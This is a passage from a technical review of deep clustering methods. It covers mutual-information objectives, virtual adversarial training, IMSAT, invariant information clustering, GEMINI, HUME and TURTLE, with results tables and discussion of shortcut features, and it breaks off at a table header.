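On CIFAR-10, feature matching beats CatGAN by less than its own variation between runs, which is 2.3 points. On MNIST, both later methods made fewer than half as many errors as CatGAN. Bad generators are also still used beyond these benchmarks. *ScarceGAN* (2025) uses one to find rare classes from few labels. CatGAN now appears mainly in comparison tables. *Learning to Score* (2025) lists its error as 1.91%, better than the 2.58% of the model that the paper introduces.

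Unsupervised comparisons are harder to read because the number of clusters differs. The figures below are errors on MNIST.

| Method | Clusters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CatGAN, fully connected | 20 | 9.70% |
| CatGAN, convolutional | 20 | 4.27% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 16 | 9.55% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 30 | 4.10% |
| Adversarially learned mixture | 10 | 2.86% |

*Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015) uses the adversarial part differently. Its main network compresses each picture into a class and a description of style, then reconstructs the picture from them, while a discriminator pushes the network to use the classes evenly. Unlike mutual information, reconstruction ties the classes to the content of the pictures. With 16 clusters, the method still put slanted and upright 1s in separate clusters.

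*Adversarially Learned Mixture Model* (2018) reports an error of 2.86% with ten clusters, so the model had no spare clusters to absorb unusual styles. The paper compares this with CatGAN's 9.70% but omits the convolutional CatGAN's 4.27%. The mixture model beats both with half as many clusters.

CatGAN has had less influence on clustering than on semi-supervised learning. It clustered digits with a deep network and mutual information in 2015, but Ohl and colleagues trace the use of mutual information in deep clustering to a 2017 method by Hu and colleagues, the first they knew of. Hu's method needs no generator and regularises the classifier with slightly altered copies of the real examples.

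## Regularising with perturbed and transformed inputs

Hu and colleagues' method uses altered copies because an input's class should not change when the input changes in ways that do not matter. This principle appeared earlier as a test for finished classes. Here the objective includes it as a penalty for giving a picture and an altered copy of it different predictions.

Penalising changes in prediction is not enough on its own, because a classifier that puts every picture in one class never changes its prediction. Researchers therefore combine the penalty with maximising mutual information between pictures and predicted classes, which discourages this collapse. They also have to decide which changes to a picture should leave its class the same.

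### Virtual adversarial training

The safest assumption is that a tiny change never matters. The simplest way to use it is to add random noise to each input and penalise any change in the prediction. But a network that withstands random noise can still change its prediction after a tiny step in one particular direction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, search for that direction. For each example x they look for the perturbation r, no longer than a radius ε, that changes the prediction most:

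r* = the r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε that maximises KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x + r))

The penalty is this largest KL divergence, averaged over the examples. The method, known as virtual adversarial training (VAT), needs no real labels because it uses the network's current prediction p(y | x) as a fixed target, or "virtual" label.

Finding r* takes a small trick. The KL divergence is zero at r = 0 and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction. The curvature does. For small r the divergence is about ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Computing H for a picture with thousands of pixels would be far too slow, so Miyato and colleagues approximate the eigenvector:

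1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the input a minute distance along d (they use 0.000001) and compute the gradient of the divergence there.
3. Rescale this gradient to length ε and use it as r*.

Repeating step 2 would bring the direction closer to the true eigenvector, but it brought no substantial improvement in their tests. The two-class case suggests why. If g is the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, then

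KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p)(g·r)²

Only the component of r along g matters, so H has only one direction with a non-zero eigenvalue, and one step finds it. With K classes there are at most K − 1 such directions. Training with the penalty takes at most about three times as long as training without it.

The formula also implies that random noise has a much weaker effect than the worst perturbation of the same length. The worst perturbation points along g and changes the logit by ε‖g‖. A random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to g when the input has many features. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, it typically changes the logit by only 1/28 as much, and the average penalty is 1/784 of the worst-case penalty.

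In semi-supervised tests with 100 labelled MNIST digits, the test error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the errors were 18.56% and 14.87%. In a larger network, adding entropy minimisation to virtual adversarial training (VAT) reduced the error from 14.18% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.77% to 4.28% on photographed house numbers.

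The two terms complement each other. Entropy minimisation alone let a network draw its decision boundary around individual points in the two-moons data. VAT penalises such a boundary because a small step from a point would cross it. VAT also acts directly on the predictions, whereas the effect of an L2 penalty on one layer depends on the weights in all the others.

### IMSAT

Hu and colleagues put this penalty in the place of RIM's penalty on the weights. They call the result information maximising self-augmented training, or IMSAT. It minimises

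R − λ (label entropy − conditional entropy)

where R is the average cross-entropy between the prediction for an example, held fixed, and the prediction for its altered copy. With the first prediction fixed, this has the same gradient as the KL divergence.

In early experiments the class sizes still drifted far from the intended ones. They therefore turned the label entropy into a constraint, and minimised R plus λ times the conditional entropy subject to

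KL(p̄ ‖ q) ≤ δ

Here q is the expected class shares, which were uniform in every experiment, and δ is 1% of the entropy of q. With ten classes, the constraint allows five classes with 12% of the examples each and five with 8%. It is too strict for the Reuters articles, where the largest of the four classes holds 43%. The true shares are at least 0.077 nats from uniform, while δ is only 0.014. A classifier that is certain about every article can put at most about 32% of them in one class, so it must misclassify at least a tenth of them.

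A perturbation that is tiny in one dataset may be large in another. Hu and colleagues set the perturbation radius ε separately for each example, at a quarter of the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour, so the radius is small where examples are dense and large where they are sparse. They used 2.5 times that distance for random perturbations, which one would expect to need a larger radius because their effect is weaker.

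These radii do not force neighbouring examples into the same class. Two neighbourhoods of this size overlap only if their examples are closer together than about half the distance to the tenth neighbour. In data with many features, the nearest neighbour tends to be almost as far away as the tenth, so most neighbourhoods will not overlap. A sufficiently flexible classifier could therefore split the examples arbitrarily without penalty. The trained classifier does not do this, which must be due to the network itself and the way it trains.

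The table gives the average matching accuracy over twelve runs. All the deep networks had two hidden layers of 1,200 units.

| Data | K-means | Linear RIM | Deep RIM | Linear, VAT | Deep, random noise | Deep, VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 53.2% | 59.6% | 58.5% | 61.1% | 89.6% | 98.4% |
| Omniglot characters | 12.0% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 12.3% | 16.4% | 24.0% |
| STL-10 photographs | 85.6% | 73.5% | 92.5% | 91.7% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
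| CIFAR-10 | 34.4% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 40.7% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| House numbers | 17.9% | 20.2% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 35.9% | 57.3% |
| Reuters articles | 54.1% | 62.8% | 62.3% | 42.9% | 71.9% | 71.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | 15.5% | 50.9% | 25.1% | 43.9% | 24.4% | 31.1% |

The result is strongest on the MNIST digits, where deep RIM was hardly better than k-means and replacing its weight penalty with VAT raised accuracy by 40 points, to 98.4%. With ten clusters, that accuracy rules out a noise class of normal size, which would lower accuracy by about nine points. So VAT kept the network from building whole classes on whatever noise patterns Springenberg saw in MNIST. Nobody has examined whether deep RIM's mistakes on these digits came from noise classes.

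The gains vary on the other datasets. On newsgroup posts, linear RIM beat every deep method by a wide margin. On Reuters and CIFAR-10, random noise did as well as VAT. For the photographs in STL-10, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues used features from a network trained with labels on ImageNet, because colour dominates the raw pixels. The STL-10 pictures also come from ImageNet. They chose λ and the strength of the weight penalty by comparing accuracies across the eight datasets, which requires labels. The comparison with RIM is still fair, since they tuned it in the same way.

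Another experiment supports the explanation that a weight penalty makes poor use of a flexible network. The network gave each digit a 16-bit code for finding similar pictures. Larger hidden layers raised the average retrieval precision from 61.2% to 83.9% with VAT, but only from 42.7% to 43.9% with the weight penalty.

On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, Hu and colleagues also tried larger changes: rotations of up to 10 degrees, slight rescaling, shifting and shearing. Accuracy was 24.0% with VAT, 45.1% with these distortions and 70.0% with both. But the dataset had only 20 drawings of each character, and they had enlarged it by applying the same random distortions 20 times to each drawing. The penalty therefore trained the network to ignore the same variation that they had added to the data.

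### Comparing the classes of two views

Ji and colleagues dropped the separate penalty. Their method, invariant information clustering, maximises the mutual information between the classes of two versions of the same picture. One version is usually the original, and the other a randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copy. For a batch of n pictures:

1. The network returns K probabilities for each picture x and K for its copy x′.
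2. Multiplying every probability for x by every probability for x′ gives a K × K table.
3. Averaging the tables over the batch, and then averaging the result with its transpose, gives the joint matrix P. Its entry P_cc′ is the probability that one view is in class c and the other in class c′.
4. The row and column sums give the share of each class, and the objective is

I = Σ_c Σ_c′ P_cc′ ln [P_cc′ / (P_c P_c′)]

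If a classifier gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 in both views of each of the eight pictures of 0s and 1s, the two diagonal entries of P are 0.41 and the other two are 0.09, so I is 0.222 nats. If that probability were 1, the diagonal entries would be 0.5 and I would reach its maximum of 0.693 nats. Putting all the pictures in one class makes I zero.

Without any transformation, the two views are identical, and every confident, balanced split reaches the maximum score, as with ordinary mutual information. Transformations can distinguish these splits. Suppose each view randomly gets either fresh stray dots or none. A classifier that sorts by the presence of dots then classifies the two views independently, so all four entries of P are 0.25 and its score drops from 0.693 to zero. A classifier that sorts by digit still scores 0.693. If the only transformation is a slight rotation,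 the dots remain and both classifiers score 0.693.

STL-10 raises a further problem because it has 13,000 pictures from the ten intended classes and 100,000 more that include other kinds of object. Ji and colleagues give the network a main output layer with ten classes and an auxiliary one with more than ten. The main layer trains only on pictures from the intended classes, while the auxiliary layer trains on all the pictures and helps the shared layers learn useful features. The researchers ignore the auxiliary layer at test time. They also make five copies of each output layer, with different random starting weights.

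| Data | K-means | Best earlier method | Two views, average copy | Two views, best copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 19.2% | 53.0% | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9% | 52.2% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR100-20 | 13.0% | 23.8% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| MNIST | 57.2% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

These networks started from random weights, without pretrained features. The average is a fairer figure than the best copy's result, since picking the best copy requires labels. Much of the result on STL-10 came from the additions, as accuracy fell from 61.0% to 44.0% without the auxiliary layer and to 52.0% without the 100,000 extra pictures. Knowing which pictures belong to the intended classes is also a kind of label, which a user with an unsorted collection would not have.

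The two views can also be neighbouring patches of a picture instead of altered copies of it. Ji and colleagues paired such patches to divide photographs into regions, assuming that adjacent patches usually show the same thing. On pictures of sky, ground and plants, their method put 72.3% of the pixels in the right class, compared with 54.0% for the best earlier method.

### Which ingredient does the work

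The two methods differ in network, input features and extra output layers, so their published scores do not show which idea is better. Peng, Desrosiers and Pedersoli (2019), in *Transformation-based Regularization for Information-based Deep Clustering*, compared them under the same conditions, with raw pixels, a single output layer and the same network for each dataset. They combined each form of mutual information with several penalties on changed predictions. These include mixup, which blends two pictures and expects a blend of their predictions, and cutout, which blanks out part of a picture. The geometric transformations are crops, rescaling, flips and colour changes, and the objective with two views always uses them. The figures are average accuracies over three runs.

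| Penalty added | Ordinary: MNIST | Ordinary: CIFAR-10 | Ordinary: house numbers | Two views: MNIST | Two views: CIFAR-10 | Two views: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 16.6% | 15.4% | 97.9% | 31.9% | 28.0% |
| VAT | 97.7% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 97.6% | 37.5% | 34.3% |
| Mixup | 34.4% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 94.1% | 39.2% | 27.0% |
| Cutout | 60.7% | 18.1% | 16.2% | 97.9% | 33.9% | 39.6% |
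| Gaussian noise | 65.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% | 94.4% | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| Geometric | 43.8% | 14.5% | 17.4% | – | – | – |

On MNIST, either VAT or the two views alone reaches about 98% accuracy. On colour photographs, adding VAT to ordinary mutual information hardly helps, and accuracy stays at 18.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. The two views nearly double that accuracy, and adding VAT to them raises it a little more.

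The kind of transformation matters as much as the objective. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 31.9% to 17.1% when the second view differed from the first only by Gaussian noise. Cutout also gave 17.1%, and none of the alternatives exceeded 20.3%. Peng and colleagues describe transformations as a "pseudo ground-truth" that helps train the model.

On MNIST, ordinary mutual information with the geometric penalty averaged 43.8% accuracy over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.8 points. Unless this is a misprint, one run sorted nearly every digit correctly and the other two did little better than guessing. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor average to strong crops, which can turn a 9 into a 0. The penalty requires the same prediction for both, whereas mutual information between views only requires that one class be predictable from the other. They did not test this explanation separately.

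Peng and colleagues also found a weakness in the way Hu and colleagues set the radius from neighbour distances. The method depends on pixel distances being meaningful, which is true for centred digits but not for photographs, so Peng and colleagues chose the radius by hand.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of input mattered more than any of the penalties. The paper's version of IMSAT reached 75.5% accuracy with features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 18.4% from pixels. Hu and colleagues had reported 45.6% with the same kind of features. The paper does not explain this 30-point difference, so small gaps between published results for clustering methods deserve little weight.

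### Shortcuts that survive small perturbations

VAT penalises classes that depend on fine detail. In experiments by Atanov and colleagues, a network learned to sort photographs by the green value of one pixel. Nudging that pixel changes the class of every photograph near the threshold, so VAT would penalise this split heavily.

VAT can favour large shortcuts, however. In the earlier description of the eight pictures, the digit feature is ±1 and the speckle feature is ±3. If a classifier sorts by digit and gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9, a perturbation of length 1 can erase the digit feature, which lowers the probability to 0.5 and gives a penalty of 0.368 nats. If the classifier sorts by speckle with the same confidence, a perturbation of that length can reduce the speckle feature only from 3 to 2, which lowers the probability only to 0.81 and gives a penalty of 0.029 nats. VAT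 therefore favours sorting by speckle, as RIM's weight penalty did.

In practice, colour is a shortcut that small perturbations leave in place. *A survey on Semi-, Self- and Unsupervised Learning for Image Classification* (2020) describes the pretrained features in IMSAT as a workaround for it. The score of 18.4% on raw CIFAR-10 pixels is consistent with clustering by colour, though Peng and colleagues did not check what those clusters were based on.

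Larger transformations can stop a classifier from basing its classes on colour or position, but they only rule out features that they change. Suppose half the photographs carry a watermark in one corner. Flipping and recolouring leave it visible, so a classifier that sorts by watermark puts both views of a photograph in the same class and scores 0.693. Cropping can help even if it doesn't always remove the mark. If it cuts the mark out of a fifth of the views, independently for the two views, the score falls to 0.237. A mark in the centre, or a hospital's characteristic stain across a whole slide, would remain in nearly every crop.

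### Transformations as hidden labels

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Converge to Surprise*, ran the most direct experiments on this problem. They split each picture into two views, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, so that the views share no pixel, and then transformed each view independently. The network has 64 possible classes and is not given the true number. Its objective rewards each class for containing both views of a picture more often than chance would predict. For example, a class that holds a tenth of all views would contain both views of 1% of the pictures by chance, and of 10% with perfect agreement. The objective is closely related to that of Ji and colleagues, but Zhang and Liu maximise it mainly by trying random changes to the weights and moving towards those that score well.

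| Data | With transformations | Without transformations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 30.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 64.1% | 26.9% |
| USPS (digits from postal mail) | 93.4% | 55.2% |

Without the transformations, the clusters followed stroke thickness, brightness and overall shape, which the two halves of a chessboard share. Some of the lost accuracy may come from splitting digits into too many clusters, which one-to-one matching counts as errors. But NMI, which penalises extra clusters less, also fell on MNIST, from 95.6% to 49.1%.

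The most common digit in USPS is 0, which some people write tall and narrow and others short and wide, so the network could put the two shapes in separate classes. For USPS, Zhang and Liu therefore added a transformation that randomly squeezes each view along one axis, which raised accuracy from 83.4% to 93.4%.

It worked because they already knew what the classes were. Someone who did not know that these were digits could not tell whether proportion was a shortcut or the intended distinction. They used the same knowledge for more ordinary choices, such as mirroring the pictures of clothing but not the digits, because a mirrored digit no longer belongs to the same class. By choosing a transformation, the user assumes that every picture has the same label as its transformed version.

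Ohl and colleagues describe this as designing the neighbourhood from which perturbations come. That seems right, and it means that these methods' scores reflect the designer's knowledge as well as the algorithm. It also explains why progress on digits carries over poorly. Zhang and Liu report weaker results on CIFAR-10, where the ways two pictures of a dog may differ are much harder to list.

The choice of transformations also affects users who don't make it themselves, because many clustering methods now start from features of networks such as DINO, which learned without labels from transformed views. Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, analyse this family of self-supervised methods as clustering. A student network sees a transformed version of a picture and learns to match the cluster probabilities that a teacher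 network assigns to the picture. To prevent collapse, these methods divide the teacher's probabilities by each cluster's share of the data and rescale them to add up to one. If the teacher gives a picture (0.6, 0.4) and the clusters hold 80% and 20% of the data, the student's target becomes (0.27, 0.73). Agreement between views and even use of the clusters are also the two parts of IMSAT, so these features depend on the transformations in the same way.

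### Image clustering in 2026

Clustering methods that start from pretrained features now almost solve several benchmarks on which Ji's networks reached about 60% accuracy. *VLM4Cluster* (2026), a benchmark of clustering methods in the era of networks pretrained on images and text, reports the accuracies below. The first row gives the average scores of Ji and colleagues for comparison.

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR100-20 | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs |
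|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two views, from raw pixels (2019) | 59.8% | 57.6% | 25.5% | – | – |
| K-means | 99.0% | 86.5% | 56.6% | 99.2% | 68.5% |
| SCAN | 99.3% | 97.0% | 67.1% | 99.6% | 71.1% |
| CPP | 98.4% | 97.1% | 65.8% | 99.6% | 77.6% |
| TEMI | 99.1% | 96.8% | 60.4% | 99.6% | 79.2% |

Most of the progress has come from better features, since plain k-means on them now far outperforms the best 2019 network trained from raw pixels. The remaining errors occur mostly where the labels follow a convention or a fine distinction. Each CIFAR100-20 class combines several kinds of object, and the ImageNet-Dogs classes are dog breeds.

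Class names still add information that clustering lacks. *Hierarchical Textual Knowledge for Enhanced Image Clustering* (2026) compares two uses of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. K-means on its features reached 80.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.4% on CIFAR-100. Using CLIP to match each picture to one of the class names reached 90.0% and 65.0%. But on a collection of textures, k-means did slightly better, 45.4% against 42.6%.

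The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the clustering method. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026), clustering bird photographs gave an ARI of 0.94 with DINOv3 features and 0.53 with CLIP features. Changing the clustering algorithm changed these scores by less than 0.03.

With good features, clusters can also avoid a shortcut such as the source of an image. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) ran k-means on features from DINOv2, an earlier version, and the clusters matched the classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy. When the pictures came from several large web collections, the clusters barely reflected which collection a picture belonged to, with an NMI of 6.6%. But the clusters of hospital slides followed the study, so a user cannot assume that the source of an image will have no effect.

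## Building a distance or pretrained features into the objective

Objectives based on transformations compare a picture only with altered copies of itself, never with a different picture of the same digit, such as another 7. A more direct remedy is to supply a distance between any two examples and reward classes that lie far apart. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering*, an earlier paper by Ohl's group, does this by changing the divergence inside mutual information.

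### Mutual information as a comparison of weights

Mutual information is also the average divergence between the data in each class and all the data:

mutual information = Σₖ p̄ₖ KL(p(x | y = k) ‖ p(x))

A discriminative classifier does not model p(x | y = k), but Bayes' theorem gives it on the N training examples. Class k puts on example i the weight

mᵢₖ = p(k | xᵢ) / Σⱼ p(k | xⱼ)

and the whole dataset puts 1/N on every example. For the classifier that gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, four of the eight pictures have a weight of 0.225 in a class and the other four have 0.025, while the dataset gives each 0.125. The divergence is 4 × 0.225 ln(0.225/0.125) + 4 × 0.025 ln(0.025/0.125) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the same figure as before.

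The sum compares the two weights on each example and never uses the example's position, which is why shuffling the predictions leaves it unchanged. Some other divergences, such as total variation, have the same blind spot. The paper therefore also tries two distances that depend on where the examples are:

- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares the average positions of two distributions, in a feature space that a kernel defines.
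- **The Wasserstein distance** treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work, amount times distance, that would reshape it into the other.

The paper calls the whole family GEMINI, for generalised mutual information. A one-vs-all version compares each class with all the data, and a one-vs-one version compares the classes with each other.

### The MMD objective on four points

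If the kernel is the ordinary inner product, the one-vs-all MMD objective is

Σₖ p̄ₖ ‖Σᵢ mᵢₖ xᵢ − x̄‖

where x̄ is the average of all the examples. Take four points on a line, at −2, −1, 1 and 2, so that x̄ = 0, and a classifier that is certain about each of them. If it puts −2 and −1 in one class, that class has an average of −1.5 and the other has 1.5. The objective is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5.

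| Classes | Mutual information | MMD objective |
|---|---|---|
| {−2, −1} and {1, 2} | 0.693 | 1.5 |
| {−2, 1} and {−1, 2} | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| {−2, 2} and {−1, 1} | 0.693 | 0 |
| {−2} and {−1, 1, 2} | 0.562 | 1.0 |

The three balanced splits tie on mutual information, but the MMD objective distinguishes between them. It even ranks the unbalanced split in the last row above the two scattered ones. This is how the model with free probabilities for every point could find the three Gaussian clouds.

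The MMD objective is closely related to k-means. When each prediction puts all its probability on one class, reducing the squared distances between examples and their centres is the same as increasing Σₖ p̄ₖ ‖centreₖ − x̄‖². The MMD objective is this sum without the square.

Without the square, the best boundary for two classes with the inner-product kernel is always straight and passes through the average of the data, whether or not there is a gap there. For the two blocks of width 1 and 2, a split at the gap scores 0.889, an equal split 0.917, and a split at the average, which cuts a sixth off the larger block, 0.926. The Wasserstein objective with ordinary distances gives the same three scores. Using a distance therefore removes scattered classes but still favours classes of even size. K-means happens to place its boundary correctly in this case.

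### Digits and photographs

The main tests trained networks from scratch, without data augmentation. The table gives the ARI on MNIST with ten clusters, for a network with one hidden layer and for the small convolutional network LeNet-5.

| Objective | One hidden layer | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.320 | 0.138 |
| Total variation, one-vs-one | 0.422 | 0.161 |
| MMD, one-vs-all | 0.373 | 0.382 |
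| Wasserstein, one-vs-all | 0.471 | 0.463 |

K-means on the pixels scored 0.367, about the same as the MMD objective, as expected from the formulas. The Wasserstein objective did clearly better than k-means. Both distances also made the result much less dependent on the network, since moving from the simple network to LeNet-5 barely changed their scores but more than halved those of mutual information and total variation.

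Clusters with an ARI of 0.47 are still far from matching the digit classes. Hu and colleagues' method with small perturbations reached a matching accuracy of 98.4% on the same data, so for digits a small-perturbation penalty worked far better than pixel distances.

Pixel distances work even worse for photographs. On CIFAR-10, k-means on the pixels has an ARI of 0.041, mutual information with LeNet-5 has 0.026, and no GEMINI based on pixel distances exceeded 0.049. The paper then measured distances between SimCLR features, which are trained to be similar for a picture and its altered copies. The best GEMINI with LeNet-5 rose to 0.157, but k-means on the same features gets 0.147, and only one of the eight combinations of network and objective that used them beat it. The SimCLR features therefore account for nearly all of the gain. They come from a network trained on crops and colour changes,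 so the transformations that the paper left out of its own training still influence the clustering through the distance.

### Where plain mutual information did well

A test with outliers went against the paper's argument. The data were three Gaussian clouds and a fourth group from a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which scatters a few points extremely far away. Each objective was used to train a small network 20 times to find four clusters.

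| Method | Average ARI |
|---|---|
| K-means | 0 |
| Gaussian mixture, best version | 0.024 |
| Mutual information | 0.939 |
| MMD, one-vs-all | 0.922 |
| Wasserstein, one-vs-all | 0.915 |
| Classifier that knows the true distributions | 0.989 |

Mutual information had the highest average of all the objectives, with a standard deviation of only 0.006. The paper attributes the objectives' general success to the network, which fits boundaries between groups without assuming anything about their shape. Four equal groups in the plane were apparently easy for it to find. The paper criticises mutual information in this test for overconfidence, since the trained network assigned points to groups with near certainty everywhere except in a thin strip along each boundary.

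In a second toy example, with two facing crescents, the mutual information objective drew a boundary that cut across both. The Wasserstein objective separated them, but only with a purpose-built distance that linked each point to its neighbours and counted the steps between any two points along the links. According to the paper, with ordinary straight-line distance the Wasserstein objective would have produced much the same wrong boundary as mutual information. Choosing the step-counting distance therefore relied on a prior guess that the classes were long connected shapes.

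GEMINI can also leave classes empty. On the crescents with five clusters allowed, the Wasserstein objective used four and mutual information used all five. On MNIST with 15 allowed, LeNet-5 ended with 11 under the Wasserstein objective, and the simple network kept all 15. The paper doesn't explain why classes empty, so the number of classes that remain is hard to rely on.

A later extension, *Sparse and geometry-aware generalisation of the mutual information for joint discriminative clustering* (2023), adds a method that selects input features during training. The method can discard features that do not help separate the clusters, but the features that separate them best may not be the ones the user cares about. For example, in the eight pictures, where the digit feature is ±1 and the speckle feature is ±3, the MMD objective is 1 for sorting by digit and 3 for sorting by speckle.

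### Searching for labels over pretrained features

Methods that measure distances between pretrained features use those features only to determine which examples are close. A second group of methods uses them to determine which labels a simple classifier could learn from them.

Gadetsky and Brbić (2023), in *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, start from the observation that a linear classifier on the features of a strong pretrained network can usually learn the categories people use, whichever network supplied the features. Their method, HUME, turns this into a search over labellings. It uses two networks and changes neither. One is trained without labels on the dataset itself, and the other is a large general-purpose network such as DINOv2. Each step of the search works as follows:

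1. A linear layer on the first network's features proposes a label for every picture in a random sample.
2. A fresh linear classifier learns these labels from the second network's features, using one part of the sample.
3. HUME measures the classifier's cross-entropy on the other part, where it has to predict labels it did not train on.
4. It adjusts the proposing layer to lower this error and to raise the label entropy, which has a weight of 10.

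Without the label entropy, the search would put every picture in one class, since that labelling is perfectly predictable from any features.

The objective resembles information maximisation because the cross-entropy between a proposed label and the classifier's prediction equals the entropy of the proposed label plus the KL divergence between the two. Minimising the cross-entropy therefore lowers the conditional entropy of the labels, as in RIM, and also penalises labels that the second network's features cannot predict.

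The table shows matching accuracy. HUME's figures combine 100 runs by majority vote.

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR100-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on both sets of features | 77.1% | 81.4% | 51.3% |
| SCAN | 77.8% | 83.3% | 45.4% |
| HUME | 90.8% | 88.4% | 55.5% |
| Linear classifier trained with labels, first network only | 88.9% | 89.5% | 72.5% |

The fairest comparison is with k-means, because SCAN did not use DINOv2 features. HUME beats k-means by 4 to 14 points. It also beats the classifier trained with labels on STL-10, but that classifier did not use DINOv2 features either. HUME assumes that the number of classes and their sizes are known.

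Gadetsky and Brbić argue that using two networks rules out spurious labellings, because a labelling that reflects the quirks of one network should not be learnable from the other's features. As evidence, they plot HUME's objective against the distance from the true labels on CIFAR-10 and find a correlation of 0.93. However, HUME's own search generated every labelling in the plot, so the correlation is weak evidence about labellings the search did not produce. The argument also applies only to labellings that reflect one network's quirks. If both networks' features record whether an image contains a blue sky, a labelling by sky is learnable from both and is not ruled out.

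### TURTLE

Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, simplified HUME and extended it to any number of networks. Their method, TURTLE, needs no network trained on the dataset. It proposes labels by averaging the outputs of softmax classifiers, one per set of features, and rewards labels that a linear classifier on each set can fit. It fits and tests these linear classifiers on the same pictures, which removes the part of the gradient that takes the most computation. On ImageNet, TURTLE took under five minutes and HUME took over three hours.

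For two classes they connect the objective to a margin. If w is the weight vector of the widest-margin classifier for a proposed labelling, then

loss ≥ constant × ‖w‖²

and a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. A labelling with a low loss must therefore have a wide gap between its classes. They call the result rather informal, since it substitutes the long-run behaviour of gradient descent into a loss computed after a limited number of steps. It leads to the same place as Zhang and Boykov's theorem about RIM, with the gap now measured in the pretrained features.

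Gadetsky and colleagues deliberately kept the labelling function linear. They expected a more flexible function to produce spurious labels, citing the search by Atanov and colleagues, which used deep networks and found labellings by colour and background.

TURTLE reached 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with features from CLIP and DINOv2, against 64.8% for k-means and 68.1% for the better version of HUME. It beat CLIP's own classifier, which uses the class names, on 15 of 26 datasets, and on 13 of 26 when it had only the same CLIP features. *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning* (2026) describes TURTLE's labels as "consistently" better than those of classifiers that use class names, which is true on average but not on every dataset. On photographs of car models, for example, TURTLE with a small CLIP network got 32.6%, while the best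 method that used class names got 62.1%.

The datasets on which TURTLE fails are more informative than its average performance. The table compares TURTLE with k-means on the same pairs of networks, and with a linear classifier trained on DINOv2 features using all the labels. TURTLE succeeds on the datasets in the first two rows.

| Data | Classes | Trained with labels | K-means | TURTLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
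| MNIST digits | 10 | 99% | 47% | 97% |
| EuroSAT satellite images | 10 | 97% | 65% | 95% |
| Facial expressions | 7 | 67% | 34% | 33–35% |
| Distance to the nearest vehicle | 4 | 77% | 50% | 39–45% |
| Lymph-node tissue, cancer or not | 2 | 88% | 60% | 50–53% |

The ranges cover different CLIP networks paired with DINOv2. In the last three rows, a linear classifier trained with labels finds the intended classes, so the features contain them, but TURTLE finds some other division. On the tissue patches it does no better than guessing, and worse than k-means. With CLIP features alone, its accuracy there was 51% to 71%, depending on the CLIP network. Dividing the patches by stain or hospital might give a wider margin than dividing them by cancer, which would fit the hospital clusters in other pathology features. However, what the two classes contained cannot be determined from the accuracies.

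The reward for label entropy probably contributes to the result on the vehicle distances, because those classes are unequal in size. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a well-chosen weight for the reward improved average accuracy on five unbalanced datasets, including the vehicle distances and the facial expressions, but made little difference on the other 21.

TURTLE can choose its settings without labels, which RIM and most of its successors cannot do. It trains 50 versions, treats each version's classes as true labels, and keeps the version whose classes a linear classifier predicts best on held-out pictures. Across the versions, this score had an average correlation of 0.61 with accuracy, and on 20 of the 26 datasets the version with the highest score was within 1.5 points of the best. But the score cannot detect a spurious labelling that generalises well. When Atanov's group trained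 networks on a labelling based on one green pixel, the networks predicted it almost perfectly on new photographs.

### What the features group together

Both families of methods now depend on what is prominent in the pretrained features. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Even when given the class names, CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land.

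Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, measured how closely clusters of such features follow a shortcut. They clustered the CLIP features of the photographs in each labelled class separately and computed the clusters' purity, which is the share of pictures that have their cluster's most common value of the spurious attribute. This is the "majority accuracy" of the first section, with the shortcut in place of the label. The purity was 93.7% for background on Waterbirds and 98.2% for gender on CelebA, where the labels are blond and not blond.

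Those numbers should be read against a baseline, because the shortcut is already unevenly spread within each class. Putting every photograph of a class in one cluster gives 86.0% on Waterbirds and 58.0% on CelebA, going by the group sizes Luo and colleagues list. The third dataset, MetaShift, contains photographs of cats and dogs with a sofa, bed, bench, bicycle or shelf.

| Data and shortcut | One cluster per class | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 |
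|---|---|---|---|---|
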